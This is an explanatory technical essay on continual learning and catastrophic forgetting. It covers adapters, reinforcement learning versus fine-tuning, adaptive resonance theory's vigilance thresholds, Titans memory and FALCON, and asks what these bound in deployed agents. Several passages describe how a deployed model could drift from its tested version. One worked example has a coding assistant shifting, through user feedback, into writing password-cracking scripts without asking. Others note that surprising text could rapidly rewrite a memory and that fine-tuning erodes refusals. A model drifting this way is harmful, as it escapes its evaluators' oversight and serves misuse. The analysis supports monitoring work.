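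An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so an operator can restore the tested version by switching the adapter off. No other method here gives as firm a guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover the model's behaviour with the adapter on, because the adapter's own weights can grow without limit.

Adapters seem to reduce forgetting in practice. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on robot-control models in which LoRA preserved vision and language abilities that full retraining often damages. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that preventing forgetting in such models required combining reinforcement learning with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Developers can also give every task its own parameters, but then the system grows with each task and has to select which part to use. Some systems add a new part only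 when an input looks unfamiliar enough.

A system can also divide learning between parts that learn at different speeds. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain has complementary learning systems. On their account, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly and so can blend them with older knowledge. The Atari agents with EWC similarly kept recent play in short-term stores and protected knowledge more slowly in their weights.

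Google researchers generalised the idea in 2025 under the name Nested Learning. They treat a model and its training algorithm as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update rate. Their test model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks, some updated often and others rarely. It outperformed comparable standard models at predicting text and finding facts in long documents. Neither test measures how far a model drifts during months of use.

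A slowly updated component limits how fast a model changes but not how far it can eventually move. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), for example, a student model learns from a teacher that is a slowly updated copy of itself and is given the correct answer as a hint. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested a version whose teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. At that rate, the original weights make up half of the teacher after 69 steps and less than 1% after 500.

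### Why reinforcement learning seems to forget less

Developers usually adapt a finished language model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

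Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on old benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics.

Suppose a coding assistant has three ways to write a function. It chooses the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, and both work. It chooses the third with probability 0.4, and that one fails. Reinforcement learning that rewards working code can remove the third and leave the other two in their old proportions, at 0.83 and 0.17. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from a programmer who always uses the second way pushes the probability of that way to 1. Both methods produce a model that always writes working code, but KL(new‖old) is 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning.

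Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for nearby solutions *RL's Razor*. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(new‖old). The proof requires all-or-nothing rewards and a convex family of policies, meaning any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. The policies a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex family.

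They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They took a small network that could already classify pictures of clothing and trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as correct for an even image. KL(old‖new), measured on the new task's inputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Total variation accounted for 80%, and the size of the weight change, weighted by Fisher information much as in EWC, accounted for only 58%. In the language models, KL(old‖new) accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

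Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on which answers the model learns to give rather than on which algorithm trains it. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the correct labels that would move the network least in KL. A network trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. On the science questions, models trained on their own current answers forgot less than models trained on outside answers, whether or not the training method also used mistakes.

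### Replications and objections

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
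|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They also attribute the difference to learning from the model's own answers. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty had little effect in most cases. Supervised training forgot much less when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, but a single batch of answers from the original model wasn't enough.

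Joshi and colleagues argue that much of this gap comes from poor training settings. They repeated the general knowledge experiment on Llama, the worst case in the table, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's gain and forgot essentially nothing. In a tool-use experiment, gentler settings lost 1.03 points on the new task but preserved 9.27 points on old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model never reached the same score on the new task.

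The objection seems right about the size of the gap, though learning from the model's own outputs still has an advantage on harder tasks. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points on old abilities, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on American bar exam questions and SDFT gained 18.5. Their results show that supervised training can retain old skills, but they don't refute the idea that KL distance causes forgetting, since gentler training may move the model less.

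Two of their other findings matter for monitoring. Most of the forgetting was in tasks that require written answers, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around safety training. None of their measures of how far the weights had moved predicted which runs would forget catastrophically.

Luo and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than people think. They trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on five recent tasks in sequence, such as navigation and reading financial charts. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 62.8% right after each task to 40.3% at the end. With GSPO, the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried, it still fell from 70.1% to 55.9%.

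They attribute the problem to measuring KL on the current task's inputs, as common methods do. Forgetting depends on behaviour on the old task's inputs, and only a KL limit on those inputs caps how much reward the model can lose on the old task. Their method has no access to old data, so it penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With this method, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. The penalty grows in proportion to the size of a change, so it resists tiny changes as strongly as large ones. With a squared penalty like EWC's, which barely resists tiny changes, average accuracy ended at 57.4%. However, the method measures changes from the latest checkpoint, so the weights could still move far from their starting values over a longer series of tasks.

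Other work has found direct exceptions to the KL rule. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than a supervised one, even though its KL from the original was larger. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six models. Theory that assumes the rule, as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) does, is subject to the same exceptions.

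The source of the training examples may explain part of the disagreement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model forgot less than a Gemma model after supervised training on answers from a larger Qwen model. On one difficult science test, the Qwen model also beat models trained by reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen model's answers probably resemble what the smaller one would have written itself.

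KL on new inputs is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't limit how much a model can forget. An assistant's answers might change little on chemistry questions but a lot on requests for malware.

### Changing domains and drifting facts

Most tests of forgetting treat the old answers as still correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) also includes facts that change, and compares eight update methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

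In one test, each method adapted a model to three unrelated domains in turn: tool use, financial questions and biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above the original model's score in all three domains.

A second test used facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, along with facts that didn't change. Scores ran from 0 to 1. SDFT now did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the changed facts best, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO had the best balance between learning the changed facts and retaining the unchanged ones.

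The ranking changed again when the model had to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise or fall. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, while GRPO got worse. With such a noisy signal, GRPO can reinforce answers that were right by luck.

SDFT's poor result on unchanged facts suggests that limiting how far each update moves a model may not protect old knowledge over several updates. In the July comparison's version of SDFT, the teacher at each stage is the model from the previous stage. Training pulled the model towards that teacher each time, but its score on unchanged facts still halved over three stages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO, a related method, had the best balance of learning and retention in its tests, but the July comparison uses modified versions of both methods.

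Two methods with tighter restrictions preserved unchanged facts best, but neither learned much. Cartridges freezes the main model and trains a small separate part for each stage, and in-place test-time training resets its weight changes after every input. The comparison used only one model, so the rankings may not carry over to larger ones.

### What perfect retention would require

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) study learners that never forget. Each task has a set of weight settings that are good enough, for example those with a loss below a chosen cut-off. To avoid forgetting, the learner's weights after each task must lie in the overlap of all the sets so far. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that finding such a point is generally NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most experts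 think none exists.

"Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard" proves that an optimal continual learner needs what the paper calls perfect memory. Suppose a network with two weights is at (1, 1) after its first task. That task may have required w₁ + w₂ = 2 or w₁ = w₂. If the next task requires w₁ = 0, the right answer is (0, 2) in the first case and (0, 0) in the second. The current weights are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which answer is right without some further record of the past. Perfect memory roughly means keeping enough information to tell such cases apart, which can be less than every old example. The result helps explain why rehearsal tends to beat penalties, which keep only a rough summary of each task.

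Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) prove in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that the memory a learner needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even if its predictor can take any form. They also show that a learner needs much less memory if it can go through the whole series of tasks repeatedly, and that the number of passes grows only logarithmically. A deployed system can't revisit past conversations unless someone recorded them. Both proofs concern the worst case, and a series of similar tasks may be much easier.

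For rehearsal, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bound the gap between a learner's loss on its training data and its expected loss over all tasks. Leaving out an average over which examples are in the store, the bound is

gap ≤ √(2σ² I / (m + n))

Here m and n are the numbers of stored and new examples, σ describes how widely losses vary, and I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training data. With 10,000 examples in total, σ = 0.5 and I = 50 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the gap is at most 0.05. Adding examples shrinks the bound only if I doesn't also increase. Wen and colleagues show that storing a single old example gives the tightest bound.

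That last result doesn't justify storing just one example, because the proof assumes that the training mix represents all the tasks fairly, and one old example beside 1,000 new ones doesn't do that. A predictor fixed in advance could be always right on the newest of ten tasks and always wrong on the other nine. It has learned nothing from the data, so I is zero and the formula gives a gap of zero, but its loss is about 0.001 on the training mix and 0.9 across all tasks. Even with a fair mix, the bound applies to an average over tasks, so it can't guarantee that any particular skill survives.

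These results and most of the methods assume that training comes in separate tasks and that the learner doesn't influence its data. EWC requires known task boundaries to set its anchor, and its derivation splits the data into independent parts. Wen and colleagues assume that the examples within each task are independent draws from one distribution. The Atari agents performed almost as well when they had to infer which game they were playing, so unlabelled tasks may be manageable. Influence over the data is harder to remove, because each update to a deployed assistant also changes what it gets feedback on.

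## Novelty thresholds that decide when and where to learn

A learner that isn't told when its task changes can compare each new input with its stored memories and use a cut-off, called a novelty threshold, to decide whether to change an old memory, start a new one or learn nothing. The best-studied example comes from adaptive resonance theory (ART), Grossberg's answer to the stability-plasticity dilemma. One version of ART has an exact limit on how far a stored memory can expand.

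### How ART handles an input

ART began in the 1970s as a theory of the brain. Grossberg and Gail Carpenter later turned it into a family of algorithms that sort inputs into categories, usually without being given the right answers. Each category has a prototype, a stored pattern that represents its members. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, set out the steps that the basic algorithms share:

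1. Activation: the algorithm scores every category by how well its prototype fits the input.
2. Choice: it picks the category with the highest score.
3. Match test: it computes another score for that category, the match, and compares it with the vigilance ρ, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Learning or reset: if the match is at least ρ, the category learns the input. If not, the algorithm rules out that category for this input and tests the next best. If every category fails, the input founds a new one.

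In ART 1, the original algorithm from 1987, each feature of an input is either present or absent. The match is the share of the input's features that also appear in the prototype. Learning deletes from the prototype every feature that the input lacks.

Suppose a coding assistant sorts requests this way with a vigilance of 0.6. One category has the prototype {Python, loop, test, database}, and a request arrives with the features {Python, loop, web}. Two of the request's three features match, which gives 0.67. Because this exceeds 0.6, the assistant adds the request to the category and shrinks the prototype to {Python, loop}. A request with the features {Java, web} would match nothing in the prototype, so the assistant would create a new category and leave the old prototype unchanged.

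Prototypes can still erode so much that a category rejects the input it was created from. If the original four-feature request comes back, only two of its features now match, and the resulting score of 0.5 is too low for the category to accept it.

### A limit on the size of a category

Fuzzy ART, which Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991) introduced in *Fuzzy ART*, handles features that vary by degree. It can prevent this kind of refusal through complement coding. Each input a has d features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm stores each feature alongside its complement:

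x = (a, 1 − a)

The entries of x always add up to d. A category is a box in the space of inputs, with lowest corner u and highest corner v, and its weights are w = (u, 1 − v). Write |x| for the sum of the entries of x, and x ∧ w for the list made by taking the smaller of each pair of entries. Then

activation = |x ∧ w| / (α + |w|)

match = |x ∧ w| / |x|

w_new = (1 − β)w + β(x ∧ w)

Here α is a small positive constant and β is the learning rate. With β = 1, known as fast learning, the box stretches just far enough to contain the new input.

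The match test limits the size of the box. The first d entries of x ∧ w give the lowest corner of the smallest box that would hold both the old box and the new input. The last d entries are 1 minus its highest corner. If R is the sum of that box's side lengths, then |x ∧ w| = d − R. Since |x| = d, the match is 1 − R/d, and requiring it to be at least ρ means that

R ≤ d(1 − ρ)

The side lengths of a category's box can therefore never add up to more than d(1 − ρ). Learning never raises a weight, because no entry of x ∧ w is larger than the matching entry of w, so the box never shrinks.

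With two features and a vigilance of 0.8, the sides of a category's box can add up to at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A category that starts at (0.3, 0.4) has weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6). The input (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and taking the smaller entries gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Their sum is 1.7, which divided by the number of features gives a match of 0.85, so the input joins the category. The box now has sides of 0.2 and 0.1. The next input, (0.7, 0.5), would stretch them to 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 0.5, which is over the limit. Its match is only 0.75, so it starts a new category.

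With fast learning, a box always contains the input that founded it, so the size limit also limits how far the category can extend from that input. In the example, no input inside the box can differ from the founding input by more than 0.4, summed over both features. The founding input also always passes its own category's match test. The size limit restricts which inputs a category can cover, but not necessarily how an agent responds to them.

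The limit applies to the sum of the sides, so it can be loose for any single feature. With ten features and the same vigilance, the sides can total as much as 2, which allows a category to span the full range of two features. If one of those features separated malware requests from harmless ones, a single category could cover both.

### What the stability theorems guarantee

Carpenter and Grossberg proved in 1987 that ART 1 forms stable categories for any binary inputs in any order. The categories stabilize because a prototype can lose features but never regain them, so a prototype with four features can change at most four times. Grossberg explains that familiar inputs eventually reach the best-fitting category without a search. The guarantee assumes suitable settings, including a fixed vigilance, and enough spare capacity for new categories.

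With complement coding, fast learning and constant vigilance, each category's box in fuzzy ART converges to a final size, because its weights can only fall and can't go below zero. If the vigilance is below 1, the number of categories is also limited, however many inputs arrive. But the theorem doesn't limit how many inputs convergence can take. A box whose sides add up to 0.3 might stay that size for a million inputs and then grow to 0.4.

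Brito da Silva and colleagues define stability as two conditions: a prototype never returns to an earlier value once it has changed, and an endless stream of inputs produces a finite number of categories. Neither condition requires an input to stay in the same category. In the example, the input (0.6, 0.5) would have joined the original category before (0.7, 0.5) arrived, with a match of exactly 0.8. Afterwards, it joins the new category even though the original box hasn't changed, because the new category has the higher activation for that input (0.95 against 0.94 when α is close to zero).

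The theorems hold for inputs in any order, but the order can change which categories form. If the same three inputs arrive as (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4), the first two share a category and the third starts its own. For this reason, adaptiveresonancelib's *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, a guide to a software library, recommends shuffling the training data, but a deployed system has to take its inputs in the order they arrive.

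### Prototypes that follow recent inputs

In *ART 2-A* (1991), Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen presented a faster algorithm for graded features, which uses a moving average. ART 2-A scales each input to length 1 and measures the match as the dot product of input and prototype, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If the match is at least ρ, the prototype moves part of the way towards the input:

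w_new = βx + (1 − β)w

The algorithm then rescales the prototype to length 1. The vigilance test looks much like fuzzy ART's, but it no longer keeps a category near its starting point.

Suppose a category starts with a prototype at 15°, the vigilance is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Inputs arrive at 45°, 60° and 75°. Each is 30° ahead of the prototype when it arrives, so its match is 0.87 and it passes. The prototype moves halfway towards each input, reaching 30°, 45° and then 60°. It is now 45° from where it started, and its match with the input that created the category is only 0.71, so that input would now fail the vigilance test.

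Vigilance in ART 2-A therefore works like a step limit. It compares each input with the latest prototype, so a series of acceptable inputs can move the prototype far from its original position. Early inputs can still have lasting effects. *Rapid category learning and recognition system*, a patent on an ART network of this kind, describes weights that stay below a cut-off permanently once they fall below it, while the weights above it follow an average of recent inputs.

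*Deep ARTMAP* (2025) describes ART algorithms as typically immune to catastrophic forgetting. This is more accurate for fuzzy ART, which stores categories as boxes, than for versions that store them as moving averages. Both methods prevent a very unfamiliar input from overwriting an old category, but only boxes also protect it from a long series of slightly unfamiliar inputs.

### Learning from matches and learning from surprise

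ART changes an old memory only if the new input already fits it reasonably well. By contrast, when an ordinary neural network is trained with a squared-error loss, the correction to an output grows in proportion to the error, so the most surprising examples tend to change the weights most.

Grossberg thinks brains need both match-based and mismatch-based learning. Recognition uses match-based learning, which refines what a person knows about familiar faces without erasing it. Match-based learning alone can't acquire anything truly new, so ART also needs the reset and the search for an unused category. Movement uses mismatch-based learning. To reach for a cup, the brain subtracts the arm's present position from its target position. The difference gives the direction and distance to move, and it is zero when the hand arrives. Learning from such mismatches overwrites old movement commands, and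 Grossberg considers this forgetting useful.

This division doesn't settle how a coding assistant should learn, because refusing to write malware involves both recognising a kind of request and choosing a response. Feedback could change the response without changing the assistant's ability to recognise malware.

Recent memory systems for language models use surprise. Titans, which the Google researchers Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni introduced at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network that keeps training while the model reads. The rest of the model's weights stay fixed. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the memory network M predicts a value v from a key k, both computed from the token. The gradient of its squared error, written ∇, measures the surprise, and the memory changes as follows:

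S_t = ηS_{t−1} − θ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} + S_t

The model computes three factors from its input. The first, θ, sets the weight of new surprise. The second, η, carries over surprise from earlier tokens, so the memory also records what follows a surprising passage. The third, α (unrelated to the α in fuzzy ART), sets how much old memory to erase.

Suppose a Titans memory is a single number, currently 1, with θ = 0.1 and the other two factors at zero. The memory moves by 0.04 if the correct value is 1.2, and by 0.8, or 20 times as far, if the correct value is 5. Fuzzy ART with a high enough vigilance would put the 5 in its own category and leave the existing category unchanged. Anyone who wants to change a Titans memory quickly therefore has a reason to supply surprising text.

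Later designs vary this rule. Atlas fits the memory to a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one. Yaad changes the error measure so that corrections stop growing once the error passes a cut-off. Hope, the Nested Learning model with fast and slow memory blocks, also builds on Titans.

Yaad's cut-off works like a step limit on the influence of a single error. Combined with steady erasure, such a limit could also bound the whole memory. If each addition is at most 0.1 and each step erases 5% of the old memory, a one-number memory that starts at zero cannot exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2. But the bound fails if the model can reduce the erasure to zero. The bound also limits distance from an empty memory, which may behave very differently from the version that evaluators tested.

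### Gates for new nodes and new conditions

The "grow when required" network, which Marsland, Shapiro and Nehmzow published in 2002, stores points called nodes, each representing a region of the data. It adds a node only if the nearest existing one matches the input poorly and has already had plenty of training. The second condition prevents the network from adding a node when an existing one just needs more training. If either condition fails, the network moves the nearest node and its neighbours towards the input. But nodes that move towards each accepted input can drift in the same way as ART 2-A's prototypes.

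These gates all test each input separately, which makes it hard to tell a lasting change from noise. A change-point detector instead adds up evidence over many inputs. Suppose programmers normally reject 20% of the coding assistant's suggestions. The detector keeps a total that rises by 0.7 after each rejection and falls by 0.3 after each acceptance, but never below zero. It signals a change when the total reaches 3. At the normal rejection rate, the total falls by an average of 0.1 per suggestion, so it usually stays low. If a team stops using a library and the rejection rate rises to 60%, the total rises by an average of 0.3 each time and reaches 3 after about ten suggestions.

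One rejection from a programmer in a bad mood wouldn't trigger this detector, but five in a row would. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but delays the response to real changes. The detector controls only when the agent learns, so once it signals a change, the update can be as large as the learning method allows.

Other systems keep a separate model for each set of conditions and add one when no existing model fits the data. Nagabandi, Finn and Levine did this in 2018 with simulated robots. One common rule scores each existing model by multiplying the number of times the system has used it by the probability it assigns to the new data. For a possible new model, a small fixed number replaces the usage count.

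For example, suppose the system has used model A 90 times and model B 10 times, and a new model counts as one use. If the new data has a probability of 0.001 under A, 0.002 under B and 0.2 under a new model, the scores are 0.09, 0.02 and 0.2, so the new model gets about 65% of the total. Like ART's reset, this protects old models by sending unfamiliar data elsewhere. It doesn't protect a model from data that the system wrongly assigns to it, and the scoring rule doesn't limit how much a model can change as it learns its share of the data.

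### Setting the vigilance

A vigilance of 0 puts every input into one category, while a vigilance of 1 gives each distinct input its own. Brito da Silva and colleagues point out that users must choose the vigilance instead of the number of categories, and that this choice is also difficult. Users often set the vigilance by hand. For instance, *A Flexible Adaptive Stable Clustering Algorithm for Archive-Scale Online Mass Spectrometry* (2026) used 0.8 for both ART 2-A and its own method when comparing them.

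High vigilance can require millions of categories. In fuzzy ART with d features and vigilance ρ, the largest possible box has equal sides of 1 − ρ, so its volume is (1 − ρ)^d. At a vigilance of 0.8, covering the whole input space takes at least 25 boxes with two features and almost 10 million with ten. Real data usually fills only a small part of the space, but noise spreads the data out. Carpenter notes that categories can multiply when fast learning is used on noisy data. She proposed distributed ART, which spreads each input's learning over several categories.

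When correct answers are available, the algorithm can adjust vigilance through match tracking. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 and an input matches a category at 0.85, but that category predicts the wrong label. The algorithm raises vigilance just above 0.85, so the category fails the test and the search continues. Grossberg gives the example of the letters E and F, which look similar enough to share a category until feedback shows they need different names. Match tracking raises vigilance by the smallest amount that corrects the error, which keeps categories as general as possible. Because vigilance never goes below the baseline, the size limit set by the baseline still holds.

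Vigilance can also depend on the memory available. *Continual Competitive Memory* (2021) implements ART-C 2A, which recalculates vigilance at every input and prevents the number of stored units from growing without limit. A fixed number of categories can cover an expanding range of inputs only if some of them become broader, so capping memory this way means giving up a fixed limit on category size.

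### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A vigilance threshold chosen for one set of data may work poorly on later data. Masuyama, Toda and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Resonance Theory-based Topological Clustering Algorithm with a Self-Adjusting Vigilance Parameter*, propose IDAT, an algorithm that calculates the threshold from recent inputs. IDAT stores nodes and links those that often respond to the same inputs, and each group of linked nodes forms a cluster.

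IDAT measures the similarity between an input and a node as 1/(1 + distance/σ), where σ reflects how widely the data varies. For each recent input, it finds the highest similarity to any other recent input. It then sets the new threshold to a quantile of these values. Which quantile it uses depends on how well connected the nodes are.

IDAT also adjusts how many recent inputs it uses. It calculates the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between them, which is close to zero when the inputs are nearly redundant. If the determinant falls below one millionth, IDAT uses fewer inputs. Otherwise, it tries using more. Masuyama and colleagues interpret a determinant below this threshold as a sign that the data is changing. That seems too strong, because the determinant can also fall as IDAT adds inputs. If every pair of inputs had a similarity of 0.5, the determinant would fall below the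 threshold at 25 inputs even if the data never changed.

The tests used 24 datasets, ranging from 150 flowers to about 245,000 samples of skin and non-skin colours. In the nonstationary version, the classes arrived one after another and the algorithm couldn't revisit old data. IDAT had the best average rank on two measures of agreement with the true classes, although two older methods, GNG and SOINN+, weren't significantly worse. IDAT also ranked best on backward transfer. It needed no tuning, while the researchers tuned GNG and several other methods using the true labels.

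IDAT also came fairly close to the right number of clusters. The researchers measured the error as the difference between the number of clusters and the number of classes, divided by the number of classes. The averages for some of the methods in the nonstationary tests were:

| Method | Average cluster error |
|---|---|
| DDVFA | 0.9 |
| IDAT | 1.7 |
| GNG | 10.2 |
| SOINN+ | 28.4 |
| CAE | 93.1 |

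DDVFA, an ART method with two fixed vigilance values, has the lowest error, but only because it often put everything into one cluster, which gives an error of just 0.9 when there are ten classes. Masuyama and colleagues suggest that its fixed thresholds stopped working as the data changed. CAE, by contrast, can create far too many clusters. On a dataset with two kinds of rice, it reached the experiment's cap of 2,000. *A Parameter-free Adaptive Resonance Theory-based Topological Clustering Algorithm Capable of Continual Learning* (Masuyama, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2026) presented CAE as needing no tuning, but removing the need for tuning doesn't by itself produce a sensible number of clusters.

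Further tests support IDAT's changing window. Performance fell most when the window could not grow or when all adjustment was turned off, and less when the window could not shrink. The full algorithm gave similar results whether it initially waited 2 or 500 inputs between adjustments.

*PHIDA* (Masuyama, Nojima and colleagues, 2026) improves how nodes form clusters by identifying dense groups of nodes and keeping each group together. It had the best final scores on 16 of the 24 nonstationary datasets by each measure of agreement, and it did significantly better than IDAT overall. When many nodes form few clusters, PHIDA lowers the vigilance threshold, whereas IDAT raises it. Since both methods do well, the direction may matter less than keeping the threshold within the range of recent similarities.

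Neither method preserves fuzzy ART's limit on the size of a category. An IDAT node is a running average, and its Mth input moves it 1/M of the way towards that input. Later inputs move it less, but the movements can still add up without limit. Even with a fixed threshold, 1,000 inputs in the same direction, each just within the accepted distance, could move a node about 6.5 times that distance. The threshold also depends on recent data, so a change in the data can loosen the test for familiarity.

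IDAT also deletes nodes when too many of them have learned only one input each, keeping only the newest of these. This saves memory and filters out noise, but it can erase a rare case that mattered.

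## What a novelty threshold does and does not bound in an agent that acts

Fuzzy ART's limit on the size of a category seems to promise a limit on behaviour. If an agent can learn from an input only by fitting it into a small box or opening a new one, its owner might expect a ceiling on how much the agent can change after release. For a reinforcement learner, that expectation rests on five premises:

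1. Each category keeps to a limited region of the input space.
2. The number of categories has a useful ceiling.
3. The action that goes with a category stays the same.
4. The features that reach the gate stay the same, so a given input always lands in the same place.
5. The threshold stays the same.

Some ART algorithms satisfy some of these premises. The premise about actions fails in almost any agent that learns from rewards, because such an agent improves by changing its actions.

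### Boxes stay put, averages wander

Fuzzy ART with fast learning keeps each category to a limited region, because vigilance caps the size of the category's box and the box always contains the input that created it. Some related models share this property. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe one, hypersphere ART, which stores balls instead of boxes. When a ball grows to include a new input, it still encloses the old ball, and vigilance caps its radius.

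Another variant, safe-µARTMAP, also tests how much a category would grow in a single update. With two features and a vigilance of 0.8, the sides of a category's box can never total more than 0.4. A growth limit of 0.05 would also prevent that total from rising by more than 0.1 per update. Vigilance is then an anchored limit on the category's size, and the extra test adds a step limit on the same quantity.

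Algorithms that store a moving average don't satisfy the premise. Take a prototype of length 1, a cosine threshold of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and rescale the prototype to length 1 after each update. An input at the edge of acceptance lies 25.8° away. Learning it turns the prototype by

arctan(0.1 sin 25.8° / (0.9 + 0.1 cos 25.8°)) ≈ 2.5°

If every input only just passes the threshold and pulls the prototype in the same direction, the input that created the prototype no longer passes after 11 updates. If features can be negative as well as positive, the prototype has turned 90° after about 36 updates and has nothing in common with its starting point, even though every input passed the threshold. Halving the learning rate only delays this to about 72 updates.

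### A finite number can still be enormous

Fuzzy ART with fast learning forms a finite number of categories at any vigilance below 1. But with d features and a vigilance of ρ, covering the whole input space takes at least (1/(1 − ρ))^d categories. An upper limit on the number of categories that holds for every possible stream of inputs can't be lower than this, because a stream might cover the whole space. The formula gives almost 10 million for ten features at a vigilance of 0.8, and 10^784 for a 784-pixel image at a vigilance of 0.9.

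Real data covers much less of the space, but the number of categories can still grow almost as fast as the data. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a version of fuzzy ART that learns labels, showing it each image once. At a vigilance of 0.9, it formed about 56,000 categories from 60,000 handwritten digits and about 114,000 from 124,800 handwritten letters. With nearly one category per image, the threshold hardly restricted what the system could store.

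A small number of categories doesn't guarantee small changes in behaviour. An agent that assigns one of two actions to each of ten categories has 1,024 possible policies, and one of them takes the opposite action to the tested version on every input. Deleting surplus categories keeps the number down but can change behaviour, since the inputs a deleted category handled must be handled some other way.

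### A familiar request and a different answer

Suppose the coding assistant has a category for requests for password-cracking scripts. It can ask what the script is for, which has a value of 0.8 because users have accepted that reply about 80% of the time. Or it can write the script at once, which has a value of 0.6. It always picks the reply with the higher value. Each reply ends the exchange, so only the immediate reward counts, and the assistant updates the value of the reply it gave:

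new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Now users start rejecting the question every time, so its reward falls to zero. Its value drops to 0.72, then 0.648, then 0.583. After three updates, the assistant writes the script without asking.

All the requests were identical and fell inside their category's box. The box didn't grow, no new category formed and the threshold didn't change. Yet in this state the total variation distance between the tested policy and the current one is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite.

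An agent that turns values into probabilities changes more smoothly. Softmax, a common rule for doing this, makes each action's probability proportional to e^(value/T). With a temperature T of 0.1, the question's probability is 0.88 at first and 0.46 after three updates. If users keep rejecting the question and its value approaches zero, the probability falls below 0.01, and the gate does not slow this decline.

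### How FALCON stores what it learns

FALCON (Fusion Architecture for Learning, Cognition and Navigation), which Ah-Hwee Tan introduced in 2004, applies ART to reinforcement learning. Each category stores a region of states, an action and a reward. Each of these has its own vigilance threshold, and an experience must meet all three before a category can learn from it.

To choose an action, the agent gives the network its current state and the highest possible reward. The network finds the category that fits best, and the agent takes that category's action. If no category fits because the situation is unfamiliar, the agent acts at random, which is a poor default for a deployed system. Afterwards, the network receives the state, the action and the actual reward, and either updates a matching category or creates a new one.

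The original FALCON handles only immediate rewards. TD-FALCON replaces the reward in each category with Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it calculates the error in this estimate:

error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. TD-FALCON then adjusts Q(s, a) to remove part of the error. Tan, Lu and Xiao (2008), in *Integrating temporal difference methods and self‐organizing neural networks for reinforcement learning*, tested it on steering through a minefield, with both immediate and delayed rewards. TD-FALCON reached stable performance much faster than standard reinforcement learners trained by gradient descent. Brito da Silva and colleagues note that the trade-off is a larger network with more categories.

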